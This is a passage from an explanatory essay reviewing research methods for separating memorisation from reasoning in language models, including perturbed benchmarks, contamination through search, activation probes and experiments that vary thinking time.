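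A model's written reasoning may still not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can reach an answer one way and justify it another way. Nwadike and colleagues therefore distinguish a *valid* solution, whose steps are correct and fit together, from a *faithful* one, which reflects what the model relied on. Yeadon and colleagues checked validity, so a model could have passed by remembering a textbook derivation, or by remembering the answer and building a derivation towards it. To test faithfulness, Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that the answer should depend on and seeing whether the model's answer changes too.

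### Asking another model to check the argument

Few evaluators can afford to have physicists read every solution, so the obvious substitute is another language model. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the 237 solutions. Without seeing the reference answer, the models flagged on average 62% of the faulty solutions and 34% of the sound ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones.

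Supplying the correct answer raised the average detection rate to 84%, but the improvement came from solutions whose final answer was wrong, where the checker could detect the mismatch without following the argument. Detection showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the working. Seven of the models then checked 82 wrong solutions after being falsely told that the final answer was correct. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether right answers rest on sound reasoning should therefore withhold the answer key from the checking model, and expect to miss some errors even then.

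### Looking for a direction inside the model

Some researchers have looked for signs of recall or reasoning in a model's internal activity rather than in its written reasoning. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. If reasoning questions tend to lie on one side of that space and recall questions on the other, a single direction may be enough to tell them apart. Hong and colleagues reported such a direction in 2025 and argued that it mediates the interplay between reasoning and memorisation. Others have since used a direction of this kind as a fixed guide while training models to reason.

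Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether the direction stays put during training. He used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers at each. Half of his 400 questions were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and half were trivia from PopQA and TriviaQA. For each layer he averaged the model's activity over the mathematics questions, did the same for the trivia, and subtracted one average from the other:

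**d** = **m**(mathematics) − **m**(trivia).

He then scored each new question by how far its activity lay along **d**. At the best layer, he could sort 99.75% of the questions correctly using this score alone, which matched the accuracy of a classifier that could use all 1,024 numbers.

Nabi next examined a version of the model that someone else had trained further on mathematics, using a method that rewards correct solutions. When he recalculated the direction for this model, it still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it pointed a different way. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, and the angle reached about 80 degrees in the middle of the network. A researcher who used the old direction to monitor the trained model could therefore be measuring something else. However, the angle alone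 doesn't prove that the old direction had stopped working, because directions at quite different angles can sometimes separate the same two groups.

It is less clear whether the direction has anything to do with reasoning. Nabi matched the two groups roughly for length, because length alone had identified 96.5% of the questions in an earlier comparison. But a simple classifier given only the words in each question still sorted 96% of them correctly. Mathematics problems and trivia use different vocabulary, and a model that registered only the topic would produce a very similar direction. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating two groups of tasks, and does not claim to have found a mechanism for reasoning.

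He also recorded the activity at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. At best, then, the direction shows how the model classified the question, which is closer to a rater's label than to a think-aloud transcript. It could help validate a set of labels if it also separated recall from reasoning among similarly worded questions on one subject, for example between questions that ask for a formula and questions that require using it. To validate the claim that a model reasoned its way to a particular answer, researchers would need to change the activity and see the answer change as predicted, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

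A mathematics problem that the model has memorised would be a particularly useful test. If the model's activity on that problem resembles its activity on trivia, the direction probably relates to how the model gets its answers. If it resembles the activity on unfamiliar mathematics problems, the direction is more likely to reflect the subject.

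## What happens when the remembered answer no longer works?

Another way to find out whether a solver remembered an answer is to change the question so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the lift in the earlier puzzle goes up six floors and down two, instead of up five and down two. Eight cycles now take it to floor 32, and the ninth upward trip reaches floor 38. A solver who memorised "12" will fail, while one who worked out the original can repeat the reasoning with the new numbers. Researchers compare accuracy before and after such changes and often treat the fall as a measure of recall, but this is right only if the change did nothing except make the remembered answer wrong.

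### The arithmetic of a fall

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly and 60 of the altered ones. If the 20 lost answers were all recalled, a quarter of the original successes depended on recall (20/80 = 0.25). Under the same assumption, if accuracy falls from *A* to *B*, the share that depended on recall is (*A* − *B*)/*A*.

The 25% estimate assumes that the altered questions are as hard as the originals and that the alteration spoils only recalled answers. If the new numbers make the calculation messier, or strange wording confuses the model, some of the 20 losses are failures of reasoning and the estimate is too high.

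The figure can also underestimate how often the model used recall. Suppose the model recalled 40 of its 80 correct answers but could have worked out 20 of those 40. After the alteration it works out those 20 and scores 60, so the formula again gives 25%, although the model recalled half of its original answers. At best, the fall in score shows how many correct answers the model could not have reached without recall.

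A control condition can show whether the alteration itself makes questions harder. Researchers make the same change to questions the model can't have seen, such as ones written last week. Suppose accuracy on these falls from 70% to 63%. The model has lost a tenth of its successes, none of which relied on memorised items. If the change is equally disruptive for the old questions, it should reduce accuracy on them from 80% to 72%. If accuracy instead falls to 60%, the additional 12 points, or 15% of the original successes, are a better estimate of how much depended on memorised items than the full 20-point drop. The new questions have to resemble the old ones in subject and difficulty for this to work. They also control only for memorised items, not memorised facts, since a question written last week can still ask for the atomic number of magnesium.

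Alterations also differ in which memories they make useless:

| Change to the question | Memory that stops working | Memory that still helps |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers in a familiar problem | The old answer | The method |
| "None of the other answers" in place of the right option | What the right option looks like | The fact itself |
| Invented names, dates and numbers in a document | Facts about the real subject | General knowledge and methods |
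| New rules of arithmetic | Sums learned under the usual rules | Ordinary arithmetic, as one step of the new calculation |
| A riddle with its trick removed | The old solution | Everyday knowledge |

An early example of the first kind was GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark that turned school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into 100 templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The paper argued that models were partly matching patterns from their training data. The models tested are long out of date, but later researchers have borrowed the design. However, a model that remembers the method will still pass, just as someone who knows the snail puzzle can solve the altered version about a lift.

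### Taking away the right option

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions after replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. This change works in any subject. They used questions from MMLU and unpublished Spanish university entrance questions, which the models were very unlikely to have seen.

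The detailed scores appear in an earlier version of the work, *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025). On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. These figures are shares of the original score, as in the formula above, not percentage points. The table shows five of the models on the English versions.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | Share lost | Private questions, before and after | Share lost |
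|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 17% | 60% → 54% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 27% | 92% → 77% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 53% | 87% → 53% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% → 30% | 62% | 75% → 41% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% → 9% | 86% | 72% → 14% | 81% |

According to the formula, these results would mean that more than half of the average model's successes on MMLU depended on recall. That can't be right, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, while a model that had lost every memory and guessed among four options would score 25%. Six of the 16 models scored below 25% on the altered MMLU, so they must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have probably learned that this option is common in tests but seldom correct. This habit is a kind of memory, but it concerns how people write tests, not the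 particular question or the fact it asks about.

The private questions serve as the control. Models lost half of their accuracy on these questions without having memorised them, so most of the fall on MMLU probably has a cause other than memorisation. The extra loss on MMLU, 7% of the original successes, is a rough estimate of how much memorising the items contributed. The estimate is uncertain because the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

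Factual questions seem to need little reasoning even after they are altered, although Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe the altered questions as forcing models to reason by elimination. If the options for the atomic number of magnesium are 10, 14, 24 and "None of the other answers", a solver who remembers 12 will see that it is missing and choose the last option, which takes recall and one very small inference. But the solver can no longer recognise the right answer on sight. A solver with only a vague memory that the number is "about 12" would have picked 12 from the original list, but may now settle for 10 or 14. The change therefore makes factual questions harder too, because the solver has to be sure enough to reject every number listed.

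One could test how much of the fall comes from the habit by first showing models some examples in which "None of the other answers" is correct as often as any other option. If accuracy recovered, the habit would be the main cause. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost much less accuracy than most of the others, perhaps because they check each option in turn. All 16 models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how far accuracy would fall in current systems.

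The researchers also compared questions in their original language with professional translations, which are less likely to appear word for word in training data. An earlier version of the paper reported larger drops for the original language and took this as a sign of recall, but the published version found minimal differences between languages. Translation is a doubtful control in any case. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) trained open models on Arabic versions of test data and tested them on the English originals. Translation hid the usual signs that a model had seen the test, but the models still benefited from having seen it, particularly those better at Arabic.

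### Fictitious twins of real documents

*MemoReason* changes facts instead of answer options. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. Each document has ten fictitious versions, which replace the names, dates and numbers but keep the sentences and structure. Hand-written rules keep each version coherent, so that casualties still add up to the stated total, events stay in order and lifespans remain plausible. In one version, an invented country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and forms a council in 1949, and the model must work out how many years passed between the two events. This requires the same subtraction as the real document, but the model has no memorized facts about Velanthor to draw on.

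The questions are new, so memorised items should matter little. Models can also read the document, so they never need to recall a fact. The test measures whether having learned the real facts still helps them.

Accuracy fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, from 95.7% on the real documents to 92.3% on the fictitious ones. By the formula, about 3.5% of its successes depended on familiar content. But its answers changed in both directions. When Sonnet answered correctly about a real document, it failed on 5.5% of the fictitious versions, and when it answered correctly about a fictitious version, it had failed on the real one 2.1% of the time. Some of the lost answers therefore look like ordinary inconsistency, which a researcher who saw only the losses might mistake for recall.

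The benchmark has some useful controls built in. Some answers change with the document and others stay the same, and some questions only require the model to find a statement in the text. Averaging the reported changes over the nine models gives the following:

| Type of question | Answer changes with the document | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Requires reasoning | −7.2 points | −2.1 points |
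| Answer stated in the text | −5.5 points | −1.5 points |

The losses are much larger where the answer changes. If invented names only made documents harder to read, the losses should be about equal in both columns, so the difference suggests that knowing the real answer helps a model with the real document. Scores on questions that involve looking up a statement, which takes hardly any reasoning, fall almost as much as scores on the reasoning questions, so a weakness in reasoning alone can't explain most of the 7.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two columns contain different questions, and some of the new answers may be harder to calculate or copy correctly.

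Models seldom seem to skip the reasoning and state the answer they remember. Among their failures on reasoning questions about the fictitious documents, the share that matched the real-world answer ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% across the nine models. The invented names may have kept the models from recalling those answers, so the researchers also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The share was still between 2.0% and 3.2%. The researchers concluded that direct recall is not the main effect of memory.

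The check covers only errors on altered documents. On a real document, a model writes the same thing whether it reads the answer or remembers it, so recall could be common there and go undetected. But the models answered nearly as many questions about Velanthor and others like it as they did on real documents, so they rarely needed to remember the answers.

How familiarity helps is still unclear. If it came from seeing a name often in training, performance should drop most on documents full of common names when those names are removed. The researchers counted how often the names occurred in the training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and found no clear relationship between frequency and the size of the drop. Familiarity might instead help a model keep track of who did what, or notice when an intermediate result looks wrong. For example, someone who knows roughly when the Apollo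 programme ended is more likely to notice a wrong date than someone reading invented history.

### New rules for old sums

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic for calculations taken from GSM8K. For instance, if the plus sign means multiplication, then 123 + 10 is 1,230. Other rules reverse the digits of every number or add a constant to each result. The benchmark deliberately uses common sums, so that a model relying on memory would give the usual answer and be wrong.

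A question whose remembered answer no longer works may be harder because it breaks a habit, because the solver has to discover the new rule, or because the new rule adds steps. O'Brien and colleagues isolated the difficulty of discovering the rule by presenting the questions in two ways. In one, the model saw only worked examples and had to infer the rule. In the other, it was also told the rule in words.

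| Model | 512 examples, no rule stated | 512 examples and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 96.4% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 47.2%, but it regained 30 points when the researchers stated the rule, so much of the problem was working out the rule rather than letting go of ordinary arithmetic. With few examples, models tended to revert to standard arithmetic, and with more examples they made new kinds of mistakes while trying to apply the altered rule. The specific wrong answer a model gives is therefore more informative than the fall in its score. For the sum above, an answer of 133 suggests that the model used the usual meaning of the plus sign, while 1,330 suggests a slip in the multiplication.

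Scores with no examples and no stated rule were mostly about 20%, the share of questions on which the usual answer still happened to be right. A solver that can't know the rules have changed can't do better, so these scores aren't evidence that models rely on memory. After eight examples, GPT-5 scored 73.3%.

### Riddles without the trick

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, which left nothing to solve, but still asked how this was possible. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles, gave each riddle to nine models ten times, and had 100 people answer six riddles each.

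| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, mean | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The formula gives 40% as the share of the models' successes on genuine riddles that depended on recall. For the human participants it gives minus 59%, which is impossible for a share. Altering the riddles changed their difficulty, because a genuine riddle requires an inventive interpretation and the altered version requires only a literal one. The two versions therefore don't take the same reasoning steps, so the 40% can't measure recall.

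The human results are still a valuable control because they make two rival explanations less likely. People found the altered riddles much easier, so the riddles were not harder in any ordinary sense. The wording might lead a cooperative reader to look for a trick, because asking how something is possible implies that it needs explaining. But people read the same wording and gave inventive answers to only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

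That leaves two explanations that involve memory. A model may have memorised the particular riddle and given its old solution (item memorisation), or it may have learned to expect a trick in anything phrased like a riddle. The second habit could mislead a model on a riddle it had never seen.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking for the exact continuation. The models that did this best reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle's wording was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered twin were 24% lower. These opposite effects are good evidence that memorised items affected the results.

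Memorised riddles can't explain all the errors, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles, but Opus answered only 34.6% of the altered ones correctly, while Gemini answered 86.0% correctly. Evidently a model can memorise a riddle and still detect that it has been changed. Llama 3.3 70B reproduced only 10% and still got about half of the altered riddles wrong. Researchers could better separate the two explanations by counting how many wrong answers repeat the old solution and how many invent a new trick. For example, answering that the horse is called Sunday suggests a memorised riddle, while answering that the cowboy crossed the date line suggests the habit of looking for a trick.

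The models answered without extended reasoning and had to explain their answers in one sentence. The results therefore reflect their first response to a riddle, and may overstate the problem for models that normally reason at length before answering.

### Rebuilding the question from its options

Researchers can also leave the questions unchanged and estimate which ones a model has seen. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this by asking models to reconstruct medical questions from their answer options.

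Models scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with options and 14.5 without. Few questions were in this group, so excluding them lowers mean accuracy only from 82.3% to 81.0% with options and from 50.9% to 48.4% without. Familiarity therefore adds at most 1.3 points to the score with options and 2.5 to the score without, provided that reconstruction identifies every question a model has memorised. It may not, because a model could remember an answer without being able to rebuild the question.

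Even these small effects may reflect easy questions rather than memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing different models on the same question, which holds its difficulty constant. Models that could reconstruct a question were hardly more likely to answer it correctly than models that couldn't. The odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no relationship, and the difference was well within the range of chance. They also had a language model inspect 120 successful reconstructions in two independent passes. Both times it classified 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

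In a further test, the researchers gave models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close to the original wording, even when the prompt named the benchmark. Word-for-word memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores, though a model could have learned a question and its answer without retaining the exact words.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested whether larger models outperform smaller ones because they have memorised more of the test. They paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers and picked out the questions that only the larger one answered correctly. If memorisation explained the advantage, the larger model should have been especially good at reconstructing these questions. It reconstructed them less often than the test questions overall, by an average of 6.5 points, and the rate was lower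 in all six pairs.

This result is partly expected, because the questions the smaller model gets wrong are harder than average, and hard questions are less easily reconstructed. It is still evidence against the idea that larger models owe their lead to item memorisation, but it doesn't show that they reason better. One of the three benchmarks, MedMCQA, mostly tests single facts, and a larger model may have learned more of the rare ones, including many it has never seen as test questions. Testing this would require giving both models the facts and checking whether the larger one still scores higher.

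## What do supplying facts and adding thinking time reveal?

A solver may fail a question because it lacks a fact, or because it can't work out what follows from the facts it has. Researchers can investigate which by supplying the facts or giving the solver more time to think, while keeping the question the same. For a language model, thinking means writing text before the answer, and users can limit this or switch it off in many recent models.

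Supplying facts is informative only when the supplied fact isn't itself the answer. If a question asks for the atomic number of magnesium, supplying that number gives the model the answer. When a question combines several facts, a rise in accuracy after supplying them suggests that missing knowledge had caused errors, while the remaining failures suggest problems with reasoning or reading.

### Four scores instead of one

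Suppose researchers give a model two tests of 100 questions each, under four conditions. The scores are invented.

| Condition | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| No facts, no thinking | 30% | 30% |
| Facts supplied, no thinking | 40% | 65% |
| No facts, thinking | 45% | 60% |
| Facts supplied, thinking | 80% | 70% |

On Test A, the facts add 10 points when the model has to answer at once and 35 when it can think. So on about a third of the questions, the thinking model failed only because it lacked a fact or didn't recall it. Thinking adds 15 points without the facts and 40 with them. The 40-point gain is better evidence of reasoning, because a model given the facts doesn't need time to recall them. The 20 questions it fails even with the facts and time to think may involve faulty reasoning, misread facts or a wrong answer key.

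The effect of thinking on Test A therefore depends on whether the model has the facts, which statisticians call an interaction. Thinking adds 40 points with the facts and 15 without them, so the interaction is 25 points. The model answers 10 more questions correctly with the facts alone, 15 more with thinking alone, and 50 more with both. If help never turns a right answer into a wrong one, at most 25 of those 50 questions can be solved with either kind of help alone, so at least 25 need both.

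On Test B the interaction is negative. The model solves 35 extra questions when given only the facts and 30 when given only thinking time, but just 40 when given both, so at least 25 questions can be solved with either one. The most likely explanation is that thinking helped the model remember the facts that the researchers would otherwise have supplied. The supplied facts might also have included a step that the model could derive. An interaction of zero is harder to interpret, because questions that need both kinds of help can offset questions that can be solved with either one.

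### What happens when models get the facts

In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested open models under all four conditions. Their multiple-choice questions require sorting, counting or comparing the members of a complete set, such as the 88 constellations that astronomers recognise. The models averaged 31.9% with the question alone, 33.9% with a full list of the set's members, and 34.1% when told to reason step by step. With both the list and the instruction, they averaged 46.8%.

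This resembles Test A, with an interaction of 10.7 points. Some interaction would occur even if knowledge and reasoning were separate, because a question that needs both fails when either is missing. But if the two success rates multiplied, the last score would have been about 36%. Presumably a model can't make much use of a list of 88 names unless it can go through them one by one, which helps little when half the names are missing. The models still failed more than half the questions, but some of those failures may not be failures of reasoning, since a list of constellations doesn't show which ones lie in the southern sky.

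Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, found almost no interaction. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, solve science questions, and extracted from its working the general facts it had used, leaving out anything that referred to the answer. They then gave these facts to two much smaller models, Qwen and Llama, and to versions of both that they had trained on examples of long reasoning. As a control, each model also got facts extracted from its own working. These are the scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test:

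| Model | With its own facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained to reason | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained to reason | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Supplying DeepSeek-R1's facts raised scores by 13 to 15 points whether or not a model had the extra training. The small models may have already known these facts and still benefited, because DeepSeek-R1 had picked out the ones that matter, which is part of solving a hard problem. For example, telling someone that D + 1 distance measurements fix a position in D dimensions gives them a strong hint about the classifier question from Humanity's Last Exam, even if they already knew that fact.

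Li and colleagues tested for this problem. They gave the original Qwen model facts taken from the reasoning of a version trained only on mathematics, and the original model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.0% to 63.7%. But when they quizzed both models directly on these facts, each scored about 82%. Supplying facts can therefore help a model that can already recall most of them when asked directly, because it had not recalled them when they were needed.

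Supplying facts can also show whether a stronger model leads only because it knows more. *FinEval-KR* (2025) tested this with finance questions. When it removed key knowledge from the prompts, the accuracy of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell by about 28% each, and GPT-4o stayed ahead in every condition. Missing facts evidently did not account for all of its lead.

### Letting the model search

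Outside the laboratory, models usually get their facts from a search engine, so it is natural to compare a model's score with search to its closed-book score, which relies on parametric knowledge alone. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using questions about facts that change quickly. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%.

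Hu and colleagues tried to explain the remaining failures of the two best models by checking whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They also gave the model that evidence alone and, if it succeeded, added back the other pages. The most common problem was distraction, where the model could answer from the right pages but went wrong when outdated or conflicting pages came with them. This failure to weigh sources is weak evidence about whether the model can carry out a derivation.

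The gain from search also doesn't reliably measure how many facts a model was missing, because a search engine can return the answer itself. Test makers publish their questions with the answers, and students post exam questions on forums. A model that searched for the lift puzzle might find a page with the answer, 12, or a worked solution to the snail puzzle.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens on medical benchmarks. Search raised the score of Tongyi DeepResearch, a system that browses the web in many steps, from 72.5% to 87.3% on the longer questions in MedMCQA. But for nearly a quarter of those questions it retrieved a page that revealed the answer. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% of the time one step later. (The first figure is somewhat too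 low, because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong.)

A leaked answer doesn't always change the result. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. Its score rose only from 97% to 99%, because it could already answer nearly all of the questions without searching. Wang and colleagues recommend testing such systems on a closed collection of documents that contains no test questions.

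Even when no page gives the answer away, a model may use search mainly to confirm what it remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions are supposed to require long web searches. With no tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them in at least one of four attempts, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. Their scores with search were close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro depended much more on search.

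Search can also cause models to lose answers. In a further experiment, the researchers let six models search a collection from which they had removed every supporting document. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. They had evidently given up many answers they could have produced from memory. Subtracting a closed-book score from a search score therefore gives a net figure, which hides both the answers lost and the answers leaked. To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days, and no model scored above 2% on these closed-book.

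### The tempting inference from thinking time

A question seems to need reasoning if a model fails it when answering at once but succeeds when it can think. Li and colleagues built a benchmark on this inference. From about 15,600 science questions, they kept the 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking and right with a lot. Human raters examined a sample of the wrong answers and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

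That is a useful check, but it also selects some questions by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time at either setting, it has a one-in-four chance of failing the short attempt and passing the long one. More importantly, the inference assumes that thinking doesn't help a model remember. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study led by researchers at Google, tested that assumption.

### Facts that models hold but can't reach

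*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that gets a fact wrong never learned it (an empty shelf) or learned it but can't recall it (a lost key). The study uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Two tests check whether a model has *encoded* a fact. Both show the model the article up to the point where the key name or date would appear. In one test it has to complete the sentence, and in the other it answers a direct question placed after the passage. The model gets eight attempts at each test without thinking, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable attempts at either test are right. The passage resembles what the model read in training, so it should prompt the memory if there is one.

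A model *knows* a fact only if it can answer four questions about it without the passage, again by majority. Two ask in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The researchers ask these questions with and without thinking, which gives five knowledge profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
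|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

A study of 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. The leading models could recall 10–20% of all the facts only with thinking. These are single facts that need no chain of steps, so a gain from thinking can't prove that a question needs reasoning.

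Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helped the models recall facts rather than derive them from other things they knew, because success depended so much on encoding. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that were not encoded. They acknowledge that inference could produce some of this difference, since a model that never learned a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to derive it. Still, names and dates can seldom be derived from other facts, so recall is the simpler explanation.

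The rule for classifying facts probably exaggerates how many a model has encoded but can't recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time, so the rule alone would make it seem to have a recall problem. In practice, a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, which reduces this effect. GPT-5 also failed the direct questions for about 17% of the facts it had encoded, so the rule doesn't explain the whole problem. Switching off thinking doesn't rule out inference, because a model can still infer within a single pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

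Thinking helped most where memory was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11 on facts from popular ones. Obscure trivia doesn't need more reasoning than famous trivia, so a larger gain from thinking doesn't show that a question requires more reasoning.

### How thinking helps a model remember

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two ways in which this happens. One works even when the thinking has no useful content. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model must have gained from the extra computation. However, filler never did as well as real thinking, and beyond a certain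 length, adding more lowered accuracy.

Thinking also helps by bringing up related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model was wrong when it answered immediately but right after listing the kings in order. It was also right when Gekhman and colleagues switched off thinking and gave it the list without the answer. A person might similarly find the atomic number of magnesium by reciting the elements. The researchers also compared simple questions with questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. They found no sign that thinking helped more with the second group, though it contained fewer than 100 of the 1,000 questions.

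Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared trivia with mathematics. These are their results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Condition | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 45.2% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| Thinking | 60.1% | 30.7% | 80.9% |
| Thinking, and told to think step by step | 61.2% | 32.0% | 80.4% |

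Thinking raised scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which ask for facts, but it raised them far more on MATH, a set of competition problems. This suggests that the size of a gain is of some help in distinguishing reasoning from recall, even if the presence of a gain isn't. But another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 65.5% on MATH without thinking and 64.9% with it. Competition mathematics surely takes some reasoning, so this model probably wrote its working into the answer when it had no separate thinking step. The lack of a gain therefore doesn't show that a question needs no reasoning.

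Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by rewarding correct answers, regardless of the thinking that came before them. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, with smaller gains on other factual tests. Its thinking became slightly longer but not visibly better, and the trained model often stated the right answer sooner. As they point out, the right thinking for a memory task is whatever brings back the memory, even if it is illogical or makes no sense to a reader.

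### Immediate and effortful answers

More thinking helps models recall facts only up to a point. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of thinking in 14 models on closed-book factual questions. Once they were doing some thinking, most models gained little accuracy from doing more. At its highest setting, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Some models made more errors when they thought longer, mainly because they attempted questions they had previously declined to answer.

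The limit has a mathematical form. For a given question, let *A* be the true answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response, and let *I* measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*).

Without outside help, a model can't put more information about the answer into its response than its weights hold, however long it thinks. If a stranger's birthday wasn't in its training data, more thinking will produce it only by luck. This fits the finding that thinking mostly recovers encoded facts. Search removes this limit. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5-mini search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%.

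Measuring accuracy at several amounts of thinking time may therefore be more informative than only comparing results with thinking on and off. The gain should level off early if the model only needed a little prompting to recall the answer, but continue with more time if the answer takes a long derivation. However, a long calculation by a memorised procedure also takes time, so a steady gain can't show that the model worked out the method.

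What thinking time does separate is immediate answers from effortful ones, and both recall and reasoning can be either:

| | Mainly recall | Mainly reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The atomic number of magnesium | The capital of the state containing Dallas, through Texas |
| Effortful | The tenth king of Nepal, after listing the first nine | The lift puzzle, for a solver who doesn't know the snail |

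*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) instead distinguishes recall from reasoning by how much intermediate transformation a task requires, and treats the difference as a matter of degree. The length of a model's thinking is a poor measure of this transformation, because meaningless filler can be as long as a derivation.

Adding thinking time reveals more when the facts are also supplied. In *KnowledgeBerg*, step-by-step reasoning added only 2 points when models had to remember the members of each set, but 13 when they were given the list. The 13-point gain can't come from remembering the members, so it is much better evidence of reasoning than a gain on the question without the list. A model may still use the time to remember a method, though.

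## Do knowledge and reasoning appear as separate abilities in benchmark scores?

Supplying facts and adding thinking time both require new experiments on every model. Benchmark scores already exist for thousands of models, so researchers have also looked for separate abilities in those scores. If recall and reasoning are separate, some models should be relatively good at one and poor at the other, and recall-heavy tests should rank models differently from reasoning-heavy ones. But models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on the other, although this is weaker evidence against two separate processes than it seems.

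### Correlations between tests

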